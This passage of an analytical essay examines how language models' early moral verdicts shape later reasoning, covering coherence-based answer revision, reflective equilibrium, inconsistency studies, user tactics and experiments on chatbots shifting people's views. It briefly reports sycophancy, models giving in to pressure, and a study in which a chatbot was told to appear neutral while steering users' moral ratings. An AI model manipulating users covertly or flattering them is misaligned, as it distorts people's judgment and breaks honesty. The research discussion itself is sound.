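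$$\chi = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(a_i \mid a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

A higher value means the model finds the whole set more likely. True answers to related questions tend to support one another, whereas a false answer often conflicts with something else the model has learned. Qiu and colleagues prove that favouring sets of answers that a model trained on a lot of text judges coherent gives the best worst-case guarantee of a certain kind about accuracy. They stress that a method with a good worst-case guarantee isn't necessarily the best in practice.

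Unlike an ordinary conversation, their procedure picks one question at random, discards the current answer, and has the model answer again with its answers to the other questions in view. It repeats this many times, so no answer stays just because it came first. After 40 rounds on sets of 100 school maths problems, a small Llama model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. On problems outside those sets, its accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%.

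Their sauce example shows why revising the first answer matters. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on burgers, and all of them also put it on their chips. Another 35% put mustard on burgers and 35% use something else, and both groups split evenly between ketchup and some other sauce for their chips. Someone who guesses a stranger's sauces one at a time will start with mustard or "something else", since each is more likely than mayonnaise. The best completion then has a probability of 0.35 × 0.5, or 0.175, compared with 0.30 for mayonnaise on both. So the most likely first answer can lead to a less coherent whole. Changing one sauce at a time is also a slow way to correct this, because almost nobody uses mayonnaise on only one of the two.

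The theory assumes that the order of the answers does not affect $\chi$. Qiu and colleagues accept that this holds only approximately for language models, and they can't say how large the error is. That assumption is the main point in dispute for someone worried about early verdicts. In preliminary runs, the procedure sometimes settled on a narrow set of coherent but poor answers, which the researchers attribute to noise from early rounds. They reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers from the initial context instead of the latest one.

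The results also depend on which model judges coherence. Qiu and colleagues tested whether models rated higher on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer, gave more coherent answers to research questions. The link between rating and coherence strengthened as the judging models grew larger, most for judges with only basic training on text and least for judges trained as chat assistants. Votes are a rough measure of truth, but if the result holds, coherence is a weaker guide to truth when judged by a chat assistant, the kind of model most people consult.

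In maths, researchers can check coherence against known answers. Qiu and colleagues extend the idea to ethics by suggesting that people came to see slavery as wrong because it conflicted with the principle of human rights. But in their account, that change depended on a new idea that contradicted existing beliefs, and the beliefs of slavery's defenders were already fairly coherent. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether what a model has learned is enough to determine a single best equilibrium.

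Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that developers already follow something like Rawls's method when they train models to behave well. On this view, the raw training text supplies initial moral judgments, human ratings filter them, and a written list of principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution, helps organise the result. Testers who try to provoke bad behaviour supply the difficult cases. Brophy wants developers to also let those cases change the principles, since at the time he regarded Anthropic's constitution as fixed.

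This is a reasonable ideal, but the comparison has a weakness under Daniels's constraint. Brophy's table of parallels lists constitutional principles as moral principles, their early drafts among the considered judgments, and constitutions again among the background theories, but a document can't give itself independent support. Brophy concedes that a constitution is an instruction set supplied by the designers, and that the designers, not the model, do the reflecting. His proposal therefore supports careful revision by a developer more than trust in the agreement a model reaches in one conversation.

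### How much is agreement worth?

Suppose the user is undecided about whether a verdict is sound, meaning that they would still accept it after thorough reflection. Suppose also that a principle the model chose independently would agree with a sound verdict 70% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time. Let $c$ be the chance that the model instead picks whatever principle fits its verdict. If the principle agrees, the probability that the verdict is sound is

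$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{agreement}) = \frac{0.7 + 0.3c}{1 + c}$$

If a model doesn't fit its principle to its verdict, agreement between the two raises the probability that the verdict is right from 50% to 70%. If the model fits the principle to the verdict 80% of the time, agreement raises that probability only to 52%. Asking for five more principles in the same conversation would help little if the model produced them all in the same way.

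But a principle that contradicts the verdict lowers the probability to 30% in this model, whatever the value of $c$, because a language model that was fitting its principle to the verdict would have agreed with it. So a user should give more weight to principles that contradict a model's earlier verdict than to principles that support it. This doesn't apply if the user pressed for the contradiction, since models often give in to pressure.

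Defenders of reflective equilibrium can point out that people have the same problem. Rawls accepted that the course of reflection might affect the principles someone reaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. The usual reply is that wide reflective equilibrium can include psychological findings about order effects, so that people can correct for those effects. A user who knows how models respond to their own verdicts can do the same, for instance by changing the order of the questions.

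### Models can also be too inconsistent

If models had trouble staying consistent, an early verdict might seem less of a worry. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, report contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons, even when the moral approach stayed the same. They gave three small models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, four situations, such as whether to lie to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. For each situation they wrote nine prompts, three each in the language of duty, outcomes and character. AI agents and people translated the replies into formal logic, and the researchers looked for conflicts between replies to prompts in the same moral language.

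The 78% figure is seven of the nine comparisons for the dementia case under duty-based prompts. The rate across all the results is much lower, and two of the published averages don't match the individual results.

| Language of the prompts | Conflicting pairs, out of 36 | Share | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 9 | 25% | 25% |
| Outcomes | 7 | 19% | 22% |
| Character | 3 | 8% | 14% |

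Overall, 19 of 108 pairs (about 18%) conflicted, but some of those conflicts are doubtful. One duty-based prompt about the mother stressed the duty to tell the truth, and another the duty to protect a vulnerable person. In Llama's replies, the answer depended on motives and consequences for the first prompt and on weighing honesty against harm for the second. Nokhiz and colleagues count this pair as inconsistent because the two conditions aren't identical, but a person could sensibly hold both views. The prompts also only hinted at a moral approach, so the models had no prior commitment to follow one.

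The study shows that small models' moral answers can change depending on which consideration the user mentions. The models answered each prompt without seeing their other replies, so a user might get similar variation by opening several new chats. Leaving an earlier answer in view can make a model less likely to change it, but without that answer the model can't detect that it is contradicting itself.

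### What can a user do about it?

The simplest precaution is to start a new conversation, which removes the verdict. In Qiu and colleagues' maths experiments, going back to the initial context for half of the answers made the runs more stable. A new conversation may also lose a good argument or facts that the user mentioned. The user can copy the argument into the new chat, but GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved toward the view in a one-sided essay no matter who had written it, so copying the best argument for each side is wiser. Saved notes from past conversations could also bring the old verdict back.

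Hiding only the verdict keeps more of the discussion. When Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma's answers to questions about latitudes, its unwarranted extra confidence disappeared, but its answers became less stable. A moral verdict is harder to hide than a single-letter answer. If a reply says that the user has no reason to feel guilty, deleting the "yes" at the start conceals little. Hiding the verdict can also remove the only record of the model's reasoning when the reasoning itself is no longer visible.

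Samway and colleagues tested reversing the order on the car dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tried it on Reddit users' personal conflicts, but another rearrangement of the prompt changed almost as many verdicts there. Reversing the order requires a second conversation, and a model asked for principles first may judge the case to fit them. If the two orders produce different verdicts, the user learns that the answer is fragile, but not which order to trust.

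Another option is to remove the label identifying whose answer it was. This has worked better on some tasks than others. On general-knowledge questions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made models' confidence more accurate by moving the models' answers into the user's message. Crediting planted moral positions to another AI made a large difference to GPT-4o but little to GPT-5.4. But a view in the user's own words can invite sycophancy, and some models rate work lower when they think it came from another AI. Presenting the view without naming a source is probably best, though its arguments will still have an effect.

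Judging cases and principles separately comes closest to meeting the demand for independence. The user could ask one chat about Tom's move and several similar cases, ask a second for principles about promises, and compare the two sets. When Singh separated evidence from verdict in a similar way, AI judges agreed with people's preferences slightly less often. Principles written without cases in view may also be too vague to settle much. Two chats with the same model share the same training, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who think differently. A friend who has heard about the case but not the principle would be a better check. Some philosophers similarly propose testing their theories against the public's judgments about cases, because those judgments don't already depend on the theories.

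Telling the model to be careful takes almost no effort, but the results are inconsistent. In the Polish criminal cases, one such instruction made GPT-4o less sensitive to the order of the evidence, while another made GPT-5.2 more sensitive to it. On opinions from Reddit, a critical-thinking prompt barely changed how far models drifted towards their starting view. Telling models to stand firm has a more predictable drawback. Bui found that it also made them reject valid corrections.

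For an important decision, it is probably worth spending a few minutes asking about the case in two new chats, one of which starts with the principles. Neither chat should include the earlier verdict, and the user can bring the best arguments from both into a final discussion.

### Does the user's own view follow the model's?

This matters more if people adopt the verdicts they read, and the most direct evidence that they do comes from trolley problems. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants read advice for or against sacrificing one person to save five, and the advice influenced their judgments whether or not it came with an argument. Nokhiz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl in which ChatGPT's inconsistent advice shifted people's judgments, and people underestimated how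 much. If a verdict without an argument can shift people's judgments, users may be adjusting their own principles to fit it, as the model does.

These participants, however, received advice on a set problem rather than talking through one of their own. Two other experiments are further from the question because they study influence that the researchers designed, which may work differently from a verdict that a model happens to give early on. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the researchers instructed a chatbot to present itself as neutral while pushing people's ratings of immoral acts in a chosen direction. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) used 18 moral dilemmas to compare the influence of people, an AI, and an AI that gave reasons, with answers chosen mostly to oppose the participants' values.

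A model's influence can be benign, as when it changes someone's mind by pointing out a fact they had missed. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose judging influence against *deliberative polls*, in which a random sample of citizens give their opinions, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts, and give their opinions again. The idea is that people who disagree about the right answer might still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind.

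The researchers had 4,088 Americans talk with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, and the rest talked about travel. The 65 proposals covered subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Their average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in the polls, but the travel group showed no such pattern.

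Deliberation had brought Democrats and Republicans 0.31 points closer together on a scale from 0 to 10, but the chatbots did not bring them closer. After the conversations, people's opinions were slightly more spread out than before, whereas in the polls they had become less spread out. The increase wasn't reliably larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain why the chatbots didn't reduce polarisation, but they didn't test this.

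The benchmark could miss the effect of an early verdict, because it compares average changes in opinion. If a model tells half its users that they may break a promise and the other half that they may not, and everyone moves towards what they were told, the average stays the same. Only the spread of opinions would increase, and sycophancy could cause that too. A better test would record each user's view of a dilemma, then randomly vary whether the model gives a verdict, which verdict it gives, and whether it does so before or after discussing the principles. If users' final views still followed a randomly chosen verdict after a full discussion of the principles, the discussion would not have corrected for the verdict's influence.
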